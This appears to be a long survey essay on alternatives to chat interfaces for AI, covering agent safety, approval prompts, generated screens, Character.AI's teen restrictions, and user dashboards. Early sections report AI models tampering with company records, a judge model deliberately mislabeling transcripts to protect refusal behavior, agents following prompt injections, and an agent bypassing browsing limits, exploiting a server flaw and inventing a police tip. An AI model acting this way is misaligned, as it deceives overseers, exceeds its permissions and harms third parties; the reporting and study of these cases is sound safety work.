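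GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Most of the founder's requests would look harmless in a chat, where the assistant has only what he tells it. In these runs, the agent had read the evidence against him in his files and should have used it to decide when to stop.

A third failure occurred without tools or a conversation. The researchers gave Claude models transcripts in which another Claude had refused an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and asked them to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always "did not comply". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt said that the wrong label would have that effect instead, the rate fell to 3%. In some runs, the model's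 reasoning reached the correct answer and then changed it to protect the refusal behavior.

This matters for the alternatives to chat because the judge was close to a task-specific tool, with a fixed input and two permitted outputs, yet the values trained into the assistant still influenced its answers. Stricter definitions of the two labels were part of the remedy, and with them Opus 4.8 answered correctly 92% of the time.

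Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined them on particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank companies or predict how often these failures happen in practice. The results do show that a model can pass the blackmail test and still misuse its position in other ways.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent often reads text that neither its developer nor its user wrote, such as emails, web pages and shared files. This text enters the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. If a web page contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, a problem known as prompt injection. A chatbot without tools can make the same mistake, but the worst result is usually a bad reply. An agent with access to someone's email could send private information to a stranger.

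Most software keeps commands and data apart. A payroll program won't double someone's salary even if the name field contains the words "pay this person double". A language model has no such barrier, because it interprets everything it reads in the same way.

The role markers in the chat template help a little, because developers train models to rank the roles by priority. The system prompt usually comes first and the user second, while the model should treat text from tools as information, not orders. During training, developers show the model conflicts between the levels and reward it for following the higher one. But the model can still misjudge a case, and the ranking offers less protection when hostile text appears somewhere the model has good reason to trust.

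Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, tested agents in simulated workplaces. The agents did ordinary tasks for dozens of turns before they came across a hidden instruction in a file of working procedures, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. These attacks succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of five models, and 75% of the time against GPT-5.1.

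Averaged across all setups, instructions in procedure files worked 69% of the time, those in emails 61% and those on web pages 38%. The models apparently gave less weight to sources that deserved less trust, which is sensible but leaves them open to attacks through trusted sources. The software around the model also mattered. The overall success rate against Sonnet 4.6 rose from 40% to 49% when the researchers moved it from OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, to a similar program called Nanobot. On Nanobot, instructions in emails worked more often than those in procedure files.

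Newer models have done much better in at least one test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with extra safeguards, and on average 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without them. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time when it had full access and 6% of the time when it used its own automatic reviewer.

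The two tests used different attacks, so they don't show a drop from 40% to almost zero. Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against an earlier Claude model, and attacks that work on one model often fail on another. Someone who could practice on the newer models would probably do better. Still, the results suggest that training and additional checks can make prompt injection much harder without changing the chat format.

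Limiting what the model can do would help more than replacing the chat window with a form. A tool that can summarize emails but not send them might produce a misleading summary, but it couldn't forward the inbox to an attacker. A form would not solve the problem, because the model behind it would still read documents as one stream of text.

### Asking the user for permission

Many agents ask before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user by default to approve or reject each command or file change. This seems like a natural safeguard for a conversational product, because the assistant explains the action and the user decides whether to allow it. But people may stop paying attention after enough of these requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

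Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, the company had 1,053 paid testers do programming tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

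The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also promoting a product that uses the classifier. Neither point easily explains why the testers got worse during a session.

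Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. They probably rejected some plans over quality, not danger. Even so, people seem more willing to exercise judgment on one meaningful decision than on dozens of small ones. A developer could improve oversight by asking users less often and about more important things, whether or not the question appears in a chat.

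People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of a February 2026 Anthropic report, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often; the rate rose from 5% to about 9%. They may have been moving from checking every step to watching for trouble.

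Growing trust is only one possible reason. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, points out that approval was the default setting, so some people may have changed it to suit their preferences once they knew the product. People who like working this way may also be the ones who keep using the product.

In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up permission to view billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. This is the sort of overreach that Li and Zhao describe,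 and the classifier, a check outside the agent, stopped it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In a separate test, the improved classifier still missed 7% of attacks from Apollo Research. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

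### Actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude did with access to the live internet. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

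*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. Claude wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," though it had seen no one. In a chat, this would have been a strange piece of fiction, but the police received it as evidence.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. They came from its own tests and internal work, so they can't show how often customers' agents do such things. They are still useful evidence because they involved real websites, while most of the agent studies described above used simulated tools or invented companies.

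The link-shortening case shows the risk of safeguards that are too narrow. Claude got around a limit in its browsing tool by using another service that was easy to reach. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects other people's websites whatever the model does, but it won't work for a customer who wants an agent to book a train, because the agent needs web access to do it.

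## Replacing conversation with task tools and generated screens

Ghosh and colleagues propose limiting how people communicate with AI. They argue that companies chose chat over other designs, and that this choice affects jobs, the environment and users' judgment. They would like more AI to be built as tools for particular tasks, with natural language as an extra.

### The argument against chatbots

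Their paper sorts harms into three layers. Harms in the model layer, such as false statements, come from the language model. Harms in the interface layer come from how people use the model, for example when a user gets a single confident answer and has nothing to compare it with. Harms in the deployment layer come from running AI on a huge scale, and include lost jobs, heavy use of electricity and water, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

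One proposed remedy is for developers to build more systems that don't rely on conversation, such as robots for chores or editing software with sliders. Another is to divide AI into modules with defined inputs and outputs, so that people could inspect or replace each one separately. The remaining chatbots could offer several perspectives and explain their answers. Governments could favor task-specific tools when they buy software, fund open models, protect workers and require environmental assessments.

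The criticism applies to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, not to customer-service bots and other specialized agents. Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversation helps language learners and some people with disabilities, but they object to chat displacing all other interfaces.

### What a form would and wouldn't fix

An appendix to the paper gives a rough idea of which harms would remain if a company kept its language model but replaced the chat window with a form or a button. It rates five classes of AI system on nine kinds of harm, based on the researchers' judgment rather than measurements. On five of the harms, including misinformation, deepfakes and environmental damage, language models get the worst rating with or without a chat interface. Adding chat worsens the rating on the other four: loss of user agency, damage to relationships, harm to workers, and the concentration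 of power.

Task-specific AI does much better in the same table, but the examples in that class are AlphaFold and FourCastNet, which are different models from the ones behind chatbots. A button that sends a hidden prompt to a chatbot's model would look like a task-specific tool, but its output could still be made up.

The harm to relationships would probably shrink the most. Ghosh and colleagues describe how someone who starts by asking for homework help can gradually move on to mental health, because the same window accepts both. A tool that takes an equation and returns a worked solution gives the user little opportunity to make that shift, and it has no character for the user to disappoint. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed Reddit posts that a classifier labeled as likely to come from teenagers. One person's chatbot acted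 upset when they planned to be away for a while. Another person felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real.

Replacing chat with a form would do much less to reduce deepfakes. Ghosh and colleagues blame chatbots for making deepfakes easy to produce, but one of their own examples is websites that turn an uploaded photo of someone into a fake nude. These sites are task-specific tools with a fixed input and output. Their narrow purpose makes them harmful, and they take even less skill to use than a chatbot.

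The evidence on lost skills is similar. One study cited to argue that chatbots erode people's abilities is about doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. Those systems highlight suspicious spots on a video screen and don't converse with anyone. If doctors get worse at finding the spots themselves, the cause is having the work done for them, which a well-designed tool may do even more smoothly than a chatbot.

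A form also wouldn't save much electricity if the same model wrote the same answer behind it. A small specialized model could save a lot, but it could do that in a chat window too. The effect on jobs is harder to judge. Ghosh and colleagues plausibly argue that conversation makes automation easier because a manager can describe a task in plain words instead of hiring programmers. Once someone has set up the automation, though, the worker it replaces is no better off if it runs through a form instead of a chat.

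### Older versions of the idea

In 1997 the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes had a version of this argument when they debated whether users should control software directly or delegate to it. Shneiderman favored direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects and see the result immediately, as when they drag a file into a folder. He thought users needed software they could predict and control, partly so they would feel responsible for what they did with it. Maes replied that computers were becoming too complicated for people to manage every task themselves, so users would need agents that learned their habits and acted for them.

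The two disagreed mainly about how much users could reasonably supervise. Maes did not think agents needed a human-like personality or would replace ordinary controls. Her position therefore supports delegation, but not the single friendly character that now usually comes with it.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied a similar distinction to the risk from very advanced AI. He suggested that such a system could be a "tool" like Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern Branwen later replied that tools tend to become agents, because a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and less valuable than one that acts.

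Events have mostly supported Branwen's argument. Claude Code used to ask permission for each command by default, but Anthropic has since handed most of those decisions to a classifier. A company that replaces its chatbot with a tool today might face the same pressure to automate once customers tire of pressing the button.

Eric Drexler offered another alternative in 2019. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of separate services, each with a limited job, including services that helped build new ones. No single system would need broad goals of its own. The modules that Ghosh and colleagues recommend resemble these services.

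Companies now sell many AI services, but a few general models run a large share of them. This weakens the safety case for task tools, because limiting the interface to one task doesn't guarantee that the system behind it is limited to that task. When researchers gave Claude a labeling job with only two permitted answers, it sometimes chose the wrong one to protect its own values. Achieving the separation Drexler proposed would require limiting the model, its training or its access to data, as well as changing the interface.

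### How the replacements work

Wattenberger, a designer, argues in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* that chat boxes lack the affordances of a well-made object, the features that show people how to use it. Rubber gloves look suited to chemicals and metal mesh gloves to sharp edges, but a chat box looks the same as a login form or a field for a credit card number. So each user has to find out by trial and error what the system does well.

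This matters for safety as well as convenience, because an empty text box doesn't show users that an assistant is good at explaining a contract but bad at counting its clauses. Wattenberger proposes building the useful context into controls. In a prototype writing tutor, users choose the type of writing, its tone and the authors who inspire them. An assistant for software documentation has sliders for details such as the reader's experience. Both tools still use a language model, but users don't need to know how to write a good prompt.

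Some tools go further and accept only one kind of input. With AlphaFold, a biologist enters the sequence of a protein's building blocks and gets a predicted three-dimensional shape and an estimate of how reliable each part is. The biologist can't ask whether the protein would make a good drug target, so AlphaFold can't give a persuasive wrong answer to that question. Researchers can also measure its error rate by comparing its predictions with shapes determined in the laboratory.

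AI can also be built into software that people already use. In 2025 Microsoft began testing an Excel function called COPILOT. A user can put it in a formula to sort 200 customer comments into complaints and compliments, and the labels appear in the cells. The user doesn't have to copy anything between windows, and the original comments stay beside the labels, so a colleague can check the labels against them. Microsoft advised people not to use the function for anything that needed to be accurate or reproducible, which includes much of the work people do in spreadsheets.

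Google's NotebookLM limits the material instead of the task. It still has a chat window, so it only partly replaces conversation. The model answers from documents the user uploads, with citations that link to the relevant passages. Ghosh and colleagues praise this design, but elsewhere in their paper they warn that citations can make users assume someone has already checked the answer. That warning applies to NotebookLM too, because a cited passage may not support the claim. The citation makes checking faster, but the user still has to open the passage.

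Generated interfaces are the most ambitious replacement because they are meant to be as general as chat. The user types a request, and the model writes the code for a screen to fit it. Anthropic's Claude Design, for instance, lets people edit a generated canvas directly instead of describing every change.

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version. The model receives long instructions on planning and design, along with tools for searching the web and making images. It then writes a complete web page, and other software fixes common errors before the user's browser displays it. A request to explain fractals in depth produced a page with a timeline, a calculator and sliders for building a snowflake pattern step by step.

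*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) adds planning and revision. The system first lists what the user needs, then maps out the screens and what each button should do, and only then writes the code. A model scores several versions against criteria written for that request, and the system revises the best one until it scores at least 90 out of 100 or has gone through five rounds.

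### Do people prefer generated screens?

In both studies, people preferred generated screens to chat answers, often by a wide margin. Leviathan and colleagues sampled 100 prompts from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and excluded eight. Raters compared pairs of results in different formats for each prompt. They preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted chat answer 82.8% of the time, and the chat answer 13.9% of the time. On a separate set of information-seeking questions, they preferred the generated page 90.5% of the time.

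Raters still preferred pages by professional web developers to the generated ones, 50% to 35%, with the rest ties. They saw finished pages, so the results don't account for the minute or two that a page often took to generate. Older models often produced broken pages (29% of the time for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the LMArena prompts), but the newest models tested produced none on those prompts.

In the same study, raters also preferred a chat answer with headings and other formatting to a plain-text answer, 81% to 1%. That gap is about as large as the one between generated pages and formatted answers, even though the two chat answers were both ordinary text replies. People evidently care a great deal about presentation, and a rater who prefers the more attractive of two answers may not have noticed which one is more accurate.

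Chen and colleagues recruited 428 regular chatbot users in the United States to compare generated interfaces with text answers to 100 requests written by an AI model. Three people judged each pair. Participants preferred the interfaces to text answers from Claude 3.7, which also built the interfaces, by 84% to 12%, and to GPT-4o's answers by 69% to 30%. The preference was strongest for data analysis, but for advanced questions about AI, people liked a straightforward explanation just as much.

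This test somewhat favored the new format, because the generated screens went through several rounds of revision and the researchers removed the interactive extras that Claude 3.7 had added to 26% of its chat answers. In a second test, 76 people each supplied five requests of the kind they normally made, and the generated interface won by only 50.8% to 41.1%. This result is probably the better guide to everyday use, and it suggests that many people would want both formats.

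Neither study measured safety. Raters didn't have to find a mistake, remember what they had read or use it to make a decision. Chen and colleagues asked people to explain their choices, and among comments about credibility and professionalism, 86.5% favored the generated interface. Some of these people found both answers reasonable but the generated one more authoritative. The researchers warn that a polished screen could make users overconfident in false information. A better test would put the same error in a chat reply and in a generated page, then count how many people caught it in each.

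Newer research tries to fit generated screens to individual tastes. *AlignUI* (2026) guides a model with preferences from 50 people, including which controls they like for a given task. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports an online study in which 12 people wrote down their preferences and compared eight pairs of screens, so that software could choose later screens for them. This could make the screens easier to use, but it also brings back the problem of training on approval. A system that learns which screens people like might learn to make a weak investment look good on a chart, much as a chatbot learns to praise a weak business plan.

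### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for teenagers

Companies have occasionally restricted conversation in products already in use. In February 2023, after long conversations had brought out the Sydney persona, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five turns per session, then began raising the limit within days. Character.AI imposed a much larger restriction.

Character.AI lets people chat with millions of characters made by other users. According to a cofounder cited in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), its users spent an average of about two hours a day on it. Several families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours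 a day, then lower that limit, and would start estimating users' ages.

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company attributed the change to concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." Its concern therefore extended to the chat format itself, and it was no longer relying on better filters alone. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users.

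Teenagers could still make videos and other content with the characters. They also got Stories, which TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes as visual adventures in which users choose how the plot develops. Stories kept the characters but replaced free conversation with a more structured activity. Comparing teenagers before and after the switch could have shown how much of the risk came from conversation, but none of the accounts cited here includes such a comparison.

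The change was also hard to enforce. Some child safety advocates praised it, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that young people could easily lie about their age when signing up. Those who couldn't get in might have gone to other chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that teenagers may choose ones with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge.

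In posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues, some users described what they felt they had lost under age restrictions. One said they had used an app to manage their mental health but no longer could because they were a minor. Another stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared hackers could identify them. Some supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else. People upset by a restriction are especially likely to post about it, and the researchers couldn't confirm anyone's age, so the posts show that these losses occur but not how common they are.

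Character.AI was losing money long before it removed chat, so its bankruptcy filing in October 2026 does not show that removing chat ruined the business. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's court declaration that the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the filings describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal costs.

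Removing a chat window stops new disclosures, but the company still has to decide what to do with the old conversations, which remain valuable. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that a bidder offered $10 million for a package including the app and its users' chat histories, on condition that the records could be transferred without asking users again.

OpenAI instead kept conversation in ChatGPT for Teens, with extra safeguards. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated the chatbot an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Americans for Responsible Innovation says that in conversations about suicide and eating disorders, the chatbot didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

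Still, a blanket ban doesn't follow from this. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms that would let children keep useful tools. The case for removing chat seems strongest for companions designed to build a relationship, and weaker for a general assistant that a teenager mostly uses to study chemistry.

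### What people lose without conversation

A chat assistant can handle a request that nobody planned for. Someone might ask it to compare two leases, explain a clause about pets and draft a polite email to the landlord. With separate tools, the same person would have to find three and move information from one to the next, perhaps making mistakes. Generated interfaces avoid some of this work, but they are slower. Chen and colleagues' system could take several minutes, and it built a screen even when a sentence would have been enough.

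Forms also leave people less room to explain themselves. An application for rent assistance might have a field for monthly income, which is hard to fill in for a delivery driver whose pay changes every week. In a conversation, the driver can explain the problem. A designer could add a box for further details, but then a model or an official has to interpret free text again. Generated screens can also exclude some disabled people. Chen and colleagues warn that these screens may not work well with the software those users rely on.

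The posts about companions describe some uses that would be difficult to fit into a form. One person tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with other people. Another practiced romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. These are individual accounts of benefits, but a safety policy based only on the harms of open conversation would leave them out.

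Making AI less noticeable also carries a risk. Ghosh and colleagues want AI to sit "quietly inside existing tools and workflows" and produce outputs that users can inspect, but people often don't inspect what an ordinary tool produces. If someone uses Excel's AI function to label customer comments and pastes the results into a report, readers will see no sign that the labels are a model's guesses. With a chatbot, at least the person who asked is reminded that the answer came from AI.

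People can trust software that has no friendly character. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was not AI and only displayed figures on a screen, but officials believed its figures when they wrongly showed that money was missing from local branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, although many of the accused insisted that they had taken nothing.

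Wattenberger also criticizes AI inside editors. When people do most of the work by pressing a magic-wand button or the Tab key, they still have to make decisions but no longer really control the result. Wattenberger calls this "No man's land" and prefers tools that suggest improvements while the person does the writing. A company that replaced its chat window with a magic-wand button could leave users with even less influence over the result, because in a chat they could at least ask the AI to explain it.

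## Adding dashboards, confidence marks and several answers to chat

An assistant's own explanations are a weak check on its answers, so some researchers have added other ways for users to judge a reply within the chat, such as a gauge, a colored warning or a second answer.

### Gauges for a chatbot

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, argue that chatbots need instruments similar to a car's fuel gauge or a coffeemaker's blinking light. They want a panel beside the chat to show, in real time, the network's internal picture of the user (the User Model) and of itself (the System Model).

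Portuguese speakers can sometimes glimpse the User Model because Portuguese usually makes a speaker choose a gender for the person they are addressing. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms while helping a user choose clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine ones when she mentioned wearing a dress. An English speaker would not see this switch, even if the same assumption affected the advice.

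The System Model might include whether the chatbot is writing fact or fiction, and the panel could light up when this suddenly changes. An assistant's position on the Assistant Axis would also be good to include. Viégas and Wattenberg also suggest a warning light for hostility toward the user, which might have helped people whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot scolded for being rude.

All this assumes that networks contain such pictures in a form people can read. There is some evidence that they do, such as a network trained only on transcripts of Othello games that developed an internal representation of the board. But Viégas and Wattenberg call their argument tentative and untested, and accept that language models might instead be a jumble of statistics. They think even an unsteady display would be useful. On a Tesla's screen, which shows the car's picture of the road, nearby cars sometimes jump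 between lanes at a stoplight. This can be jarring, but it reminds the driver that the picture is imperfect.

Users might not welcome some accurate readings, such as a coding assistant's estimate of their programming skill. Attackers could also use the gauges to see whether they were getting closer to a harmful reply. Viégas and Wattenberg expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, just as the benefits of speedometers outweigh the risk of tempting some drivers to see how fast a car can go. They leave open whether a model could learn to make the gauges misleading. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning suggests that this could happen if a developer trained a model to produce good readings, because the readings might improve without the behavior improving.

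### How TalkTuner works

A year later, Chen, Wu and colleagues described TalkTuner, a working dashboard they had built with Viégas and Wattenberg, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). TalkTuner runs on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and displays the model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

To find these guesses inside the model, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics they already knew. No suitable collection existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama write 13,900 conversations with invented users. GPT-4 then read the conversations and guessed the users' characteristics. Its guesses matched the intended label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it usually couldn't determine education.

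Next, the researchers added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations that the model computed at the end of it. They used these to train probes, which are simple formulas that turn activations into a probability. For instance:

probability that the user is an adolescent = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Each x is an activation, and each w is a weight learned from the conversations. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 3 gives about 95%. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the characteristic, when tested on invented conversations kept out of training.

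A probe might detect information that has no effect on the model's replies. To check this, the researchers trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's last message, and used their weights as directions in which to push the model:

new activation = old activation + 8 × direction for the chosen group

They applied this push in ten of the model's layers while it answered 30 questions for each characteristic, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers written for contrasting groups, such as adolescents and older adults, and matched them to the correct groups 93% to 100% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

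Some effects were worse than a change of style. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the model originally suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that no direct flights were available. A user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income.

TalkTuner's dashboard sits to the left of an ordinary chat window. Each user characteristic starts as "unknown", and the panel then shows the most likely value with a percentage. Users can correct a guess by pinning a value, such as setting "male" to 100%, and the model rewrites its answer to match.

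### What users did with the dashboard

The researchers had 19 people ask TalkTuner for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each person did one task with ordinary chat, one with the display, and one with the display and the controls. After six turns, the probes' guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The probes probably did better on the invented users because the models had written those users' conversations to reflect their characteristics.

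Even when the model guessed wrong about a user, seeing the guess on the dashboard could help explain the chatbot's behavior. One man kept getting recommendations for dresses, and the dashboard showed that this was because the model was treating him as a woman.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. One asked for a 10-day itinerary for the Maldives, and the model cut the trip to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low on the dashboard. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. In an ordinary chat window, participants would have had to think for themselves that answers might vary with the user, and then write a prompt describing a different user. Five said they preferred the dashboard controls to writing such prompts.

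The dashboard's effect on trust is harder to judge. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it guessed who they were. This is a weak reason for trust, because a chatbot that correctly identifies someone as a woman in her twenties can still be wrong about flights. A dashboard might therefore increase misplaced trust when its guesses are right. The study doesn't show whether the dashboard reduces over-reliance, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the advice or measure whether people's decisions improved.

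Participants were more willing to use the dashboard than ordinary chat, and rated their wish to see the chatbot's guesses about them at an average of 6.11 out of 7. Five felt uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. One participant pointed out that without the dashboard, people wouldn't know how much the chatbot had inferred about them. Sixteen of the 19 were students or researchers, and they used TalkTuner for only one session, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that people would still look at the dashboard after a month.

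Goodfire, a startup, and Transluce, a nonprofit, have since worked on related interfaces that show certain features of a chatbot's internal state and let users adjust them (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025). These interfaces provide some information about the System Model but don't explicitly cover the User Model. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that adjustable dashboards could help protect children, and that standards could one day set limits on the readings, much as speed limits rely on speedometers. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) wrote that December that the two researchers also wanted to test how TalkTuner empowers users.

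### Over-reliance without conversation

A dashboard can show users why an answer might suit someone else, but it doesn't show them which sentences are false. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) examined how often people notice false information. The researchers asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles. In each of five tasks, participants compared two SUVs and tried to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine that returned links, and the others used an AI tool running on GPT-3.5.

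The researchers designed the AI tool to answer each query separately and instructed it to reject any reference to an earlier question. This made it easier to compare the two kinds of answer without also changing whether people could hold a conversation.

In the first four tasks, people chose correctly 95% of the time with the AI and 92% with ordinary search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the whole experiment, AI users averaged 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for search users. AI users also rated the experience higher, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.10.

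The fifth task included a Toyota 4Runner because GPT-3.5 often mixed up its seats-up and seats-down cargo space. Accuracy was 93% with ordinary search but only 47% with the AI. Of the 51 people using the AI, 27 got a wrong answer from it. All 27 chose the wrong vehicle, and none of them tried rewording the question or looking up the measurement again. The other 24 got accurate information and chose correctly. The two groups still rated their tools as equally reliable.

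This is strong evidence that people can over-rely on AI without a conversation or a friendly character. The AI's answer looked complete, and the tool provided no sources, so people had little to check it against. But search users could also find web pages with the correct measurements, so the 46-point gap reflects better information as well as more careful checking. A search engine that returned the same wrong figure at the top of every page might have misled people too.

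How people asked the question also mattered. Most of those who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted in the whole question. All 11 people who made at least four queries received accurate information. Asking smaller questions probably helped, but people chose how to search, so those who made more queries may also have been more careful in other ways.

### Coloring the doubtful numbers

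In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether colored marks could help people notice errors. They had 120 people do three similar tasks with an AI tool running on GPT-3. One group saw plain text, another saw the tool's low-confidence measurements highlighted in red, and a third group saw both these red highlights and green ones for high-confidence measurements.

The software based the colors on token probabilities. If the tool gave a measurement as 47.2, the software looked up how likely the model had been to write "47" at that point. A probability of 50% or less produced a red highlight, and anything higher counted as high confidence.

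On the third task, the difficult one, only 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colors. The marks helped mainly by leading people to check. In the two groups with highlights, 31 people began the task with a complex question comparing both vehicles, and 15 of them made a meaningful follow-up query. Of the 19 people in the plain-text group who began with such a question, at most two made one.

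The highlights doubled accuracy, which is a large effect, but more than 40% of people still chose wrongly with them. The experimental conditions were also ideal for the highlights. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for every query except the first in the third task, so errors were likely to appear in red and a second query was likely to correct them. In ordinary use, a model can be confident and wrong, and it may repeat the mistake when asked again.

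The experiment shows that people respond to good warnings, but not that developers can produce them reliably. Token probabilities don't always match the chance that the answer is right, and preference training can make the match worse. A probability can also be low because there are several good ways to phrase something, although this is less of a problem for measurements. Spatharioti and colleagues cite earlier research by Vasconcelos and colleagues on AI-written code, which found that highlighting code a programmer was likely to edit worked better than highlighting low-probability tokens. Predicting edits requires data on what people correct.

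People took somewhat longer with the highlights because they made more queries. Average ratings of the experience fell from 4.2 to 3.9 with red highlights and 3.7 with both colors, but these differences were not statistically significant. It's unclear whether the benefit would last, since three tasks are too few to tell. People approving Claude Code's commands became less likely to notice dangerous ones during a long session. Users might similarly learn to ignore red numbers, especially if most turned out to be right.

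Highlights and an opening such as "I'm not sure, but" can both reduce over-reliance. Highlights also show the user exactly what to look up, such as a number marked in red. But they can't mark a missing fact, so they would have done little for someone whose chatbot never asked about their diabetes.

### Showing a second answer

Most chat assistants show only one reply, so users can't see when a second attempt would have contradicted it. Google's Bard, launched in March 2023, let users open other drafts of its replies, which Google presented as a way to pick the best starting point. Choosing between drafts is useful for writing a birthday speech, but users can pick a favorite without checking the facts.

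In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing several answers helps people read more critically. They first asked ChatGPT 20 questions that people often get wrong, repeating or rephrasing each one. The answers sometimes differed in their conclusions, but more often only in their wording.

In the main experiment, 252 people read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct passages named the United Kingdom, and the incorrect ones named Germany. The supporting details were otherwise similar, and participants couldn't search for more information. They then answered three questions about what they had read.

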